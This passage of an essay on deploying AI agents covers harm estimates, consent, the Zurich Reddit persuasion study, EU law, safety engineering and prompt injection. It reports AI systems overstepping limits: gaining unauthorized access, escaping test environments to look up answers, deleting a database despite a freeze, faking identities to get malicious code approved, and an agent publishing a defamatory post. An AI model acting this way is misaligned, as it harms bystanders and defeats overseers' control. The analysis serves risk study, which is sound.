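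The joint statement partly supports her argument. Two companies separately found weaknesses, though they did not say whether they had found the same ones, and they noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". Even the announcement may help rivals, because they now know there are weaknesses to find. Secrecy can probably delay others, but nobody outside the two companies and the government has enough information to estimate for how long.

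A delay is useful if people can replace whatever the discovery endangers. The owner of a leaked password can't make the thief forget it, but can change it. Organisations can similarly move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods that are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics without these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027.

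The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), had made a similar point about the July discoveries. He thought AI could not have become good at breaking codes at a better time, because the world was already changing its cryptography. His exception was that AI might solve all the hard mathematical problems that cryptography relies on, which would leave no secure replacement to move to.

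Replacing weak encryption also protects only messages sent afterwards. A thief who copied a client's encrypted messages last year may be able to use the weakness to read them next year, even if the surveyors have changed their encryption by then.

### How much harm gets through

Many failures of agents are repeated actions, so people can estimate how much damage an agent will do before somebody stops it. Suppose a fault makes every message from a mail agent harmful. The number of harmful messages is then

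N = c × r × (d + s)

where c is the number of copies with the fault, r is the number of messages each sends per hour, d is the time in hours until somebody notices, and s is the time it takes to stop the agent after that. The table starts with an agent that goes wrong overnight.

| Arrangement | Copies | Messages per hour | Hours to notice and stop | Harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is watching | 1 | 200 | 8.5 | 1,700 |
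| The office limits the rate | 1 | 10 | 8.5 | 85 |
| The office limits the rate and adds an alarm | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| A thousand offices do the same | 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 5,000 |

A rate limit helps even if nobody knows what the fault will be, and it gives people the slack that Perrow found missing in tightly coupled systems. But the formula measures only the number of messages, not the harm each one does. If the first message contains a client's medical history, preventing the next 1,699 does little for that client. The office has to keep information this sensitive out of the agent's reach.

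How quickly someone notices a loss also affects whether backups can undo it. Suppose the surveyors keep each nightly backup for 30 days, and the agent deletes a folder that nobody opens for six weeks. By then, every backup that contained the folder is gone. The office could keep one backup a month for several years at little cost, or have a program report any unusually large deletion the next morning.

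Even specialist companies have been slow to notice failures. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), by the technical writer Kinza Yasar, lists these incidents disclosed in July and August 2026:

- Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' live systems in three incidents, one of which went undetected for months.
- Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a security test.
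- An Anthropic model under test at the AI Security Institute created false identities to persuade a developer to approve malicious code.
- Moonshot's Kimi K3 left its test environment to look up answers.

This is a journalist's selection of known cases, and it doesn't include the number of tests in which nothing went wrong, so it can't show how often containment fails. It does show that containment failed at several leading developers within a short time. Some of the models got out through openings that people had left by mistake, such as an internet connection.

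Stopping a failure can take much longer than noticing it. OpenAI admitted in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). When one of its agents reached an outside chatbot in September, stopping the work took ten times as long as detecting the problem. A faster way to stop the agent would have helped far more than faster detection.

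Somebody needs the authority to stop an agent without first winning an argument about whether the danger is real. The dispute over Fable 5 shows how hard this is to arrange once a model has been released. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it thought a minor jailbreak did not justify withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people. It has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could find it.

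The surveyors need only a simpler rule. If the agent tries to send more than ten messages in an hour or delete more than ten files, the mail system can suspend its access automatically, even overnight. The office manager can check the log when she arrives and decide whether to restore access.

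## Who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it

An automatic cut-off limits how many people the agent can harm, but the surveyors must still justify exposing those people to risk. When the office manager lets the agent run her own calendar, she chooses the risk, gets the benefit and can switch the agent off. A client whose valuation passes through the agent chose the surveyors, but she did not choose to have them use the agent. If somebody tells her about it, she can object or go to another firm.

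A bystander can do neither. Suppose a client writes to the office about a boundary dispute and mentions that her neighbor is ill and will soon have to sell her house. The neighbor has never dealt with the surveyors. If the agent forwards the letter to a man who wants to buy the house, the neighbor may have to accept a lower price.

### Why consent breaks down

People give informed consent when they know what they are agreeing to and are free to refuse. The surveyors can ask all their clients for consent, but they can't ask a neighbor mentioned in a letter that only the agent has read, because they don't know the neighbor is involved.

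Experimenters have duties to particular people but can't tell who those people are, which Mollen calls the identification problem. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing on public roads killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road near Tempe, Arizona. The software did not recognize that the car would hit her, and the person monitoring it was distracted by a phone. Neither Uber nor the state had told the public about the test. Uber could have asked its test drivers for consent, but it had no way of knowing that Herzberg would cross that road.

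How hard it is to identify the people who bear the risk depends on where the test takes place. Facebook knew whose news feeds it had altered in a study of users' moods, and Amazon could list the staff in a warehouse where it tried out a robot. The Dutch police couldn't list everyone who walked down a nightlife street in Eindhoven while they tested software for spotting fights. An office that tests an agent on its mailbox can list its clients, but not everyone its clients write about.

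Without such a list, the surveyors can't tell the neighbor afterwards what happened or compensate her. Mollen gives the extreme example of France's nuclear tests in the Algerian Sahara. By the time France offered compensation in 2010, many victims had died and others were hard to trace. Nomads had also melted down contaminated scrap from the test sites to make jewelry and kitchen utensils, which spread the harm far beyond the original area.

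The political scientists Rose McDermott and Peter Hatemi, whom Mollen quotes, think researchers give up on consent too easily. "If one can manipulate millions, then one can consent millions," they write, and they suggest phone alerts, billboards and broadcasts. The surveyors could add a notice to every email that mentions the agent and gives another address for confidential matters. The client might then leave her neighbor's illness out of the letter. But the neighbor would never see the notice, and seeing it would not count as consent.

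Even with a complete list, the surveyors would lack facts people need to consent. Van de Poel thinks this problem is smaller in medicine, because doctors usually know the possible effects of a trial drug. The surveyors could instead describe the limits of the agent's trial, for example that it can draft replies but can't send them. People can agree to a limit like this without knowing every possible failure, so containment also makes consent more meaningful.

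Van de Poel objects to giving each individual a veto, and even a small chance of refusal makes such a veto a serious obstacle. Suppose a year's mail mentions 5,000 outsiders, each with a 99.9 percent chance of agreeing. The chance that all of them would agree is less than 1 percent. Medicine mostly avoids this problem, because a patient who refuses a drug doesn't stop anyone else from taking it. Van de Poel contrasts the particles in sunscreen, whose risk falls largely on the user, with a nuclear meltdown, which endangers everybody nearby. A client of the surveyors can opt out alone, but the office would have to keep every client's letters from the agent to be sure of leaving the neighbor out.

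### Approval on everyone's behalf

Van de Poel wants democratic approval in place of individual consent. Suppose the town's elected council approves a trial that lets local firms use mail agents. The neighbor can vote for the council, and no single objector can block the trial. But the firms and clients who gain will easily outnumber the few people whose secrets leak. Van de Poel recognizes that collective consent could lead to a tyranny of the majority, and he relies on several of his sixteen conditions to prevent it, including the right to withdraw and compensation for harm.

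Those two safeguards do little for the neighbor as long as nobody knows she is affected, so the council would have to protect her through the terms of its permission. For example, it could require a person to check any outgoing message that contains medical details.

### A fair exchange of risks

Mollen cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's distinction between two ways of weighing risks. Collective weighing allows a risk if the total benefits outweigh the total risks, while individual weighing allows it only if each exposed person's own benefit outweighs their own risk.

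Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that the agent sends the letter to the buyer, who then pays $20,000 less for the house. The neighbor's expected loss is $2. If the mailbox contains letters about 50 people in her position, their combined expected loss is $100, while the office saves $1,000 in six months. The trial passes collective weighing but fails individual weighing because the neighbor gains nothing. Strict individual weighing would also rule out driving a delivery van past her house with someone else's parcel.

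In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson proposed that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risks by other people, except when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, people can accept the danger from other drivers because they benefit from driving too.

The neighbor might be part of such an exchange if her doctor, bank and lawyer used agents that were as careful with other people's secrets, and she got quicker or cheaper service through them. But few firms use agents during an early trial, so she bears a risk for the surveyors' benefit and may get nothing back. This counts against the argument that early deployment is the safest time to learn, because although fewer people face the risk then, those who do are less likely to benefit. The surveyors could make the exchange fairer by buying insurance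 that pays outsiders as well as clients, though she could claim only if she found out about the leak.

### Her prospects or her loss

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an action. They usually compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up, so small gains for a thousand people can't outweigh a disaster for one person. They disagree about how to apply this method to risks.

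On the ex ante view, the neighbor's objection depends on her prospects before the trial. Her expected loss is $2, while the surveyors would lose $1,000 by giving up the agent, so she couldn't reasonably reject the trial. Johann Frick defends this view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) with an example about a million children threatened by a deadly virus. One vaccine would save all of them but leave each with a paralyzed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. Frick favors the second vaccine because it gives every child better prospects, although about 1,000 children would die.

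On the ex post view, the person who can object is the one who ends up harmed. Sophia Reibetanz argued in 1998 that if people know somebody will suffer a harm, they should count it in full even if they can't yet name the victim. Suppose a thousand offices each have 50 letters like the one about the neighbor. About five people will lose $20,000 each, and the chance that nobody will is less than 1 percent. No office saves that much in six months, so the victims could reject the practice.

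For a single office, the chance that anyone loses the $20,000 is only about half a percent. Multiplied by that chance, the loss counts as about $100, less than the office saves. With these numbers, a trial in one office passes on either view, but a release to a thousand offices passes only on the ex ante view.

The ex post view seems too strict because it would forbid air travel. Sooner or later a plane will crash and kill somebody on the ground, who will lose more than any passenger would by staying at home. The ex ante view might allow dangerous medical experiments on a few citizens chosen by lottery, if the lottery improved everyone's prospects before the draw, and this seems too permissive. Frick replies that experimenters must be able to justify each step to every person it affects, using what they know at the time. After the draw, nobody could justify the experiments to the people chosen.

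This reply matters for live trials because people learn more as a trial continues. If the surveyors see in the log that the agent has prepared a message to the buyer with the neighbor's letter attached, her chance of harm is no longer one in 10,000. They must stop that message even if doing so spoils the trial.

The ex ante view can also require too few precautions. Suppose a $50 filter would prevent all 50 possible leaks. The filter would save $100 on average, but no single person could object to an expected loss of more than $2. British safety law, which the next section covers, would require the filter unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

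### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Unlike the surveyors, the University of Zurich researchers who tested AI persuasion on Reddit could have contacted their subjects but chose not to.

They worked in r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, then award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how they assigned posts at random to three conditions between November 2024 and March 2025:

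- Language models saw only the post.
- Models also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from up to 100 earlier posts and comments.
- A model trained on comments that had won deltas wrote in the forum's own style.

The system prepared 16 replies to each post, and another model picked the best one. A researcher checked that reply for harmful content, and an account that looked like an ordinary user's posted it, typically about 15 minutes after the original post. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments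 in all.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that won a delta | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models with personal details | 18 percent | 13 to 25 percent |
| Models with the post alone | 17 percent | 12 to 23 percent |
| Model trained on the forum's style | 9 percent | 5 to 14 percent |
| Human users | 3 percent | 2 to 3 percent |

The comparison with human users is weaker than it looks. The researchers randomized the three AI conditions, but people chose which posts to answer. The researchers also excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts because they had been deleted. Profiling the posters, the most invasive part of the study, raised the success rate by only about one percentage point, far too little to distinguish from chance.

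When the university's ethics committee considered the plan in April 2024, it called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, according to Swissinfo. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the committee also wanted a better justification for the method. The researchers did not follow the recommendations, though their summary described the study as approved. The university said the committee's advice was not binding. iAfrica reports that the researchers even told the models that the users had given informed consent.

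The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment on 26 April 2025. The researchers apologized for breaking the rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that telling users would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify it. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, 2025) says the researchers wronged the groups the accounts impersonated as well as the users.

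The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first declined to stop publication, because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university later said the results would not be published, while Reddit's chief lawyer threatened legal action. The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before similar studies.

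Some research without consent is legitimate. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* lists the conditions under which American rules let an ethics board waive consent, though those rules did not govern the Zurich team. The risk must be minimal, the waiver must not harm people's rights or welfare, the study must be impracticable without it, and researchers should inform people afterwards where appropriate. The Zurich team had a reasonable argument that the study was impracticable without a waiver, since people who know they are debating a machine may respond differently. The claim of minimal risk is much weaker, because the accounts told people false stories of trauma and nobody measured the effect on them. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, told Horizons in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that participants provide a service,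 so researchers must inform them of even low risks.

The researchers could also have consulted the moderators, who say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. If the moderators had refused, the researchers would have known that the closest thing to a representative body opposed the study. They could already have inferred much the same from the forum's rule. The moderators also noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method doesn't deceive anybody, though it can't show how a real poster would respond to a new argument.

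### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, rejected the change. The project required a person to be involved in new code contributions, and he had prepared this task to help beginners learn. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about his "prejudice" (Willison, 2026).

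Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post was about 1,100 words long and contained obvious inventions. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link to its blog instead of reading his account. The technology site Ars Technica then published an article that attributed quotations made up by an AI to him, and had to withdraw it.

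The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, and the operator had told it to blog often about its work. When it reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. After the complaints began, the operator told the agent only to act more professionally, and kept it running for six days after the attack.

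The agent's instruction file described it as a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down when it was right. The file also let the agent rewrite it, so Shambaugh can't tell who wrote each line. He puts the chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction or approval at 75 percent, that the operator directed or approved it at 20 percent, and that a person was posing as an agent at 5 percent. The speed of the research and writing supports the first explanation, but much of the other evidence comes from an operator nobody can question. If there was an agent, its operator was at best careless, because they let it write publicly about anyone without a check.

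The operator contained the agent, but mainly to protect themselves. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it couldn't leak the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no company could see everything the agent was doing. None of these measures protected Shambaugh, and switching models made it harder for any one company to notice a problem.

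Mollen worries about experimenters who can't identify the people they affect. In Shambaugh's case, the affected person couldn't identify the experimenter. He could ask the operator to shut the agent down, and it stopped being active on GitHub, but there was nobody he could identify to ask for compensation. Code-hosting sites could reduce this problem by requiring a verified person behind every agent's account and revealing that person's name only after a serious complaint.

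Like the Zurich researchers, the operator ignored a community's existing rule about AI contributions. Each could have learned what the community thought from its rule, without a new democratic body.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act exempts most testing before a product is sold, but not tests under real-world conditions. Articles 60 and 61 cover such tests of high-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring, education and policing. The main requirements are:

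- The developer submits a plan to a regulator, which has 30 days to respond. In most countries, silence counts as approval.
- The test lasts no longer than six months, with one possible extension of six months.
- Participants consent beforehand, after learning the test's purpose, its duration and their rights.
- Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it, and can have their personal data deleted.
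- People can reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

Police can test a system without the subjects' consent if asking for it would prevent the test and the test doesn't harm them. Mollen also questions the value of consent from people with few alternatives, such as a job applicant whose only suitable employer is running a test.

Requiring decisions to be reversible suits an agent that ranks job applicants, because an employer can reconsider a rejected candidate before filling the job. The requirement is harder to apply to an agent that sends messages, because the effect of a message can't be fully undone once a stranger has read it.

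A developer can also test a system in a regulatory sandbox, where it tries out a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. This is different from the isolated computing environments in earlier sections. Under Article 57, the regulator helps the developer identify risks to health, safety and basic rights, and can stop the test. A developer that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines, but is still liable for harm to other people.

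The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for the listed uses moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Articles 60 and 61, which let a developer try out a system before it meets the duties for sale, belong to a separate chapter that the original Act scheduled for August 2026. The delay gives developers less reason to use these articles, because until December 2027 a company can sell a hiring agent without meeting those duties.

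Many trials of agents fall outside the two articles altogether.

| Trial | Do Articles 60 and 61 apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company tests an agent that ranks job applicants before selling it | Yes | Hiring is a listed use |
| The surveyors try out their mail agent | Probably not | Sorting and answering mail is not a listed use |
| A supplier studies the logs of an agent it already sells | No | The agent is already on the market |
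| The Zurich study | No | It ended before the rules applied, and persuasion in a debating forum is not a listed use |
| The operator of MJ Rathbun lets it write code and a blog | No | Neither activity is a listed use |

Even in a test that the articles cover, the right to consent belongs to "subjects", which the Act defines as people who participate in the test. Someone mentioned in an applicant's letter would probably not count. The surveyors' neighbor would have to rely on other laws. If the office were in the European Union, data protection law would cover her medical details whether a clerk or an agent leaked them. She could claim compensation for an unlawful leak, but she would first have to find out how the buyer knew she was ill.

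## When to accept a risk and when to redesign the agent

The neighbor would not need compensation if the agent had been unable to forward her letter. The surveyors can change the agent so that it can't forward such letters, or leave it unchanged and accept the risk of a leak. Engineers who design machines and chemical plants have faced this choice for decades, and they largely agree on the order in which to consider the options.

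### The order of safeguards

Under ISO 12100, the international standard for machine safety, designers first try to remove or reduce a hazard through the design itself. They then add guards against the remaining danger, and use warnings and training only for what the guards can't handle. For the mail agent, removing its ability to delete permanently is a design change, a limit on deletions per hour is a guard, and an instruction never to delete contracts is a warning. Jason Lemkin's code freeze was also only a warning, and Replit's agent deleted his database anyway.

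A warning works only if the person or agent that receives it follows it every time. A guard needs less attention, but it can fail, and somebody can switch it off. A function that the agent doesn't have needs no attention, and removing it also prevents unforeseen harms that depend on it.

After an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in 1974, the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz became the best-known advocate of removing hazards. The plant had held many tons of hot, flammable cyclohexane. Other engineers looked for better ways to prevent leaks, but Kletz asked why the plant needed so much of it. He called a 1977 lecture "What you don't have, can't leak". The 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, supported his argument. The gas that killed thousands of people there was an intermediate product in making a pesticide, and the factory stored it for convenience.

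Kletz called plants that avoid hazards in this way "inherently safer". Four of his methods have fairly close equivalents for an agent.

| Method | In a chemical plant | In the mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intensification | Keep less of the dangerous substance | Give the agent this month's files instead of twenty years of them |
| Substitution | Use a safer substance | Let a simple program with fixed rules file the invoices |
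| Attenuation | Use the substance under milder conditions | Let the agent draft messages but not send them |
| Simplification | Build with fewer parts that can go wrong | Connect the agent to two tools instead of twelve |

Each of these changes takes something useful away from the agent, so the office still has to decide how far to go.

### Gross disproportion

Under British safety law, an employer must adopt a safeguard unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The rule comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the unsupported side of an underground roadway fell on him. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains in *ALARP "at a glance"* that this differs from simply balancing costs and benefits, because an employer may have to adopt a safeguard even if it costs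 more than the harm it prevents. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

The disproportion factor is the highest acceptable ratio of cost to benefit. HSE has no formula for this factor, but some of its inspectors start from figures HSE gave a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant. The factor was up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it was 2 when the risk was low and 10 when it was high. The judgment in the *Edwards* case, which HSE quotes, likewise gives cost less weight as the risk grows.

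HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in any year. Preventing it over the plant's 25-year life is worth about £9,300 at 2003 values. HSE thinks the company is unlikely to have to spend more than 10 times that amount, so it might have to spend up to about £93,000.

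With a factor of 2, the surveyors would have to buy the filter against leaks even if it cost $200 instead of $50, although it saves only $100 on average. The test also protects the neighbor better than a comparison of the office's own gains and losses would, because the checklist counts reductions in risk to the public as benefits but counts only the costs that the employer pays. For fixed industrial sites, HSE (2025) also expects companies to consider people outside the site. According to a presentation by the UK Ministry of Defence (2019), HSE ignores an employer's size and finances when it judges the cost, so a small firm can't use lack of money as an excuse.

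These rules cover health and safety, so the surveyors can apply them to lost files only by analogy. The surveyors also can't use a calculation to justify skipping established good practice, such as keeping backups. HSE expects employers to follow whatever good practice exists for a new technology and then ask what more they can do. It also accepts that accidents will sometimes happen even when an employer has done enough.

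### The price of recoverable deletion

Suppose the surveyors' business has grown. The agent now takes 20,000 actions a month, and each saves about 15 seconds of staff time. At $40 an hour, that saves $40,000 a year. Once in every 50,000 actions, the agent permanently deletes something it shouldn't, at an average cost of $5,000 to the office and its clients. That makes 4.8 such deletions a year, for an expected annual loss of $24,000.

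The office could make deletions recoverable by keeping deleted files for 90 days in a separate store that the agent can't access. This costs $6,000 to set up and $100 a month to run, or $7,200 in the first year, and removes 95 percent of the loss. The remaining 5 percent comes from deletions that nobody notices in time. Alternatively, a person could approve every action. At ten seconds each, this would take 667 hours a year and cost about $26,700. The table is based on the generous assumption that the person catches every mistake.

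| Arrangement | Cost in the first year | Expected loss left | What the agent is worth after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $0 | $24,000 | $16,000 |
| Recoverable deletion | $7,200 | $1,200 | $31,600 |
| Approval of every action | $26,700 | $0 | $13,300 |
| Both safeguards | $33,900 | $0 | $6,100 |

Recoverable deletion is worthwhile because it costs $7,200 and saves $22,800. Approval costs $26,700, slightly more than the $24,000 loss it would prevent on its own. An office with no other safeguard would still have to require it under the British test, because the cost is only 1.1 times the loss. Once deletion is recoverable, approval would prevent only $1,200 of loss, and its cost would be 22 times that amount. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the office would not have to spend more than $12,000 to prevent that loss. If the surveyors redesign the agent first, they can defend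 accepting the remaining risk, and they avoid checks that would take up two-thirds of the time the agent saves.

They should still look for cheaper safeguards. If 2 percent of the agent's actions are deletions, approving only those would take about 13 hours a year and cost $530, which is worth paying if it prevents half of the remaining loss. But it would be a poor substitute for the redesign, because the person approving deletions would have to spot one wrong deletion among about a thousand correct ones, and would miss files that the agent lost by other means. *Agents of Chaos* describes an agent that had no tool for deleting mail and reset its whole email setup instead.

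The surveyors are unlikely to know the rate of wrongful deletion this precisely. Suppose they have only a trial of 3,000 actions with no wrongful deletions. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 20 wrongful deletions and a loss of $100,000 a month. Before anyone concludes that a safeguard costs too much, HSE's checklist usually requires a sensitivity analysis, which shows how much the answer depends on uncertain figures.

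The uncertainty makes the case for redesign much stronger, because the same $7,200 might now prevent more than $1.1 million of losses a year. It also means the office can't yet justify accepting the remaining risk, because the remaining 5 percent of the possible loss is $60,000 a year, more than twice the cost of approving every action.

The office could therefore make deletion recoverable, approve every action for a while, and count the mistakes. To stop approving actions at a factor of 10, it would need the remaining loss to be below $2,670 a year, which means fewer than about 1 wrongful deletion in 22,500 actions. About 67,000 actions without a wrongful deletion would be enough evidence, and would take the agent a little over three months. But if the true rate is 1 in 50,000, the agent has only about a 26 percent chance of completing that many without one, so the office would probably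 have to count for longer.

### Conscious acceptance

Once the surveyors have reduced the risk as far as they reasonably can, somebody has to accept what remains. The Ministry of Defence's safety process also puts risk acceptance directly after risk reduction. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk acceptance in its risk management vocabulary as an "informed decision to take a particular risk", so a risk that nobody noticed has not been accepted.

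The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the most detailed procedure in its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). Before a federal agency runs a computer system, a senior official has to authorize it and take responsibility for the risk. Staff can prepare the documents, but the official can't delegate the decision. The authorization has a termination date unless the agency monitors the system continuously, and a major change or a breach can prompt a new review.

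NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations document the remaining risks to an AI system's buyers and users. This recommendation doesn't cover bystanders such as the neighbor, although other parts of the framework cover effects on communities and society.

The surveyors can fit the same elements on one page:

- **Owner.** A named partner accepts the risk. This person can pay for further safeguards or switch the agent off, which the office manager may have no authority to do.
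- **Residual risk.** The office expects about one permanent loss every four years, costing $5,000, most likely of a file that nobody opens for months.
- **Expiry.** The acceptance ends after six months.
- **Triggers for an earlier review.** These are a permanent loss, a new model from the supplier, access to a new kind of file, or news of a similar fault in another office.

If the agent keeps deleting files after the six months end, the expiry date is only a reminder. The mail system should instead suspend deletion until the partner signs again.

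OpenAI's arrangements include some of these elements. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and senior leadership approves or rejects them under the oversight of a board committee. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also commits the company to reassessing its safeguards if new evidence emerges. OpenAI has since asked for a fuller record called a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks. It concedes that it can't yet make safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

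Fortune (2025) reported criticism of another clause in the framework, which says OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promised to confirm first that the overall risk had changed and to announce any adjustment. Still, a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's model any safer, yet the clause could lead the company to accept more risk because of it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" threshold for hacking.

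### How acceptance turns into habit

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan showed that formal risk acceptance can become less rigorous over time, even in an organisation that keeps careful records. She studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design allowed no damage to them, but engineers found a damaged ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied it, decided that enough margin remained, and recorded the risk as acceptable. When later flights had more damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In 1985 a manager placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for one flight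 after another. Engineers had begun work on a better joint, but NASA kept launching with the old one. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the rockets' manufacturer warned that cold weather would stiffen the rings, and their managers overruled them.

Vaughan concluded that the people involved had mostly followed the rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. NASA had responsible officials, written records and regular reviews, so the surveyors' one-page record won't protect them by itself. At each renewal, the partner should compare the agent's behavior with the limits in the first record, because small increases are easy to miss when people look only at the previous record.

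Two years without a permanent loss can also mislead the partner. At the accepted rate, the office has about a 62 percent chance of going that long without one. If the risk were twice as high, the chance would still be 38 percent. Two such years are therefore weak evidence that the agent has become safer, though they may feel like a good reason to give it more access. Simon Willison had this kind of growing trust in mind when he predicted a "Challenger disaster" for AI agents.

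Human approval is especially likely to become a habit, because someone who has approved 5,000 harmless actions may stop reading the next ones. Recoverable deletion still works when people stop paying attention, unless somebody turns it off to save storage.

### Contingent and fundamental failures

Accepting a risk for six months makes more sense if somebody is likely to fix the fault in that time. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, distinguishes contingent failures, which better engineering would probably fix, from fundamental ones, which come from how developers build today's agents and may require a different design.

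One failure can have both a contingent and a fundamental part. An agent in the study announced that it would reply silently by email, then posted about the matter in a public channel. Developers can give an agent a private workspace, so the lack of one is contingent. But an agent that doesn't track who can see each channel may still post private material in the wrong channel, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this problem is fundamental.

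Shapira and colleagues also compare what the agents did with how well the agents recognized their own limits. They use a scale from 0 to 5 borrowed from the computer scientist Reuth Mirsky. An agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined tasks, and one at level 3 can also tell when to hand a task to a person. The agents in the study installed software and changed their own settings, which fits level 4, but they had only a level 2 understanding of what they were doing. Shapira and colleagues doubt that better tools alone can close this gap, and warn that making agents more capable without solving the fundamental problems may make them less safe.

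For a contingent failure, the surveyors can ask the supplier when a repair will arrive and accept the risk until then. If the failure is fundamental, a repair is unlikely to arrive before their acceptance of the risk expires, so they will have to change what the agent can do or stop using it for that task. The classification applies only to current designs, so they should check it again when the supplier changes the model.

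### Prompt injection

Shapira and colleagues' main example of a fundamental failure is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in text it was only meant to read. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and cannot reliably tell which words it should obey. The researchers call this "a structural feature, not a fixable bug", and think it would remain even if developers added a way to check who sent each message.

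OpenAI said much the same in December 2025, writing that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gives a reason. They tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most had seemed to stop nearly every attack, but attacks adapted to each defense got past most of the 12 more than 90 percent of the time.

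Models have improved since then. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports that OpenAI's model of that name resisted prompt injection better than its predecessor and was less prone to destructive actions. A lower failure rate helps a great deal against accidents but less against an attacker, who can keep trying until something works. The surveyors should assume that a planted instruction will sometimes succeed, and limit the harm it can cause.

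Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) does this by limiting which abilities an agent can combine. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of the following:

- It reads material from people its owner has no reason to trust.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or send messages to the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The surveyors' mail agent has all three, because it reads strangers' mail, opens client files and sends replies, but the surveyors could remove any one of the three.

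| What the office takes away | What the agent can still do | What it costs the office |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers' mail | Work on client files at a colleague's request | Staff have to open and sort new mail |
| Private data | Answer general questions about prices and opening hours | Staff handle everything about a particular client |
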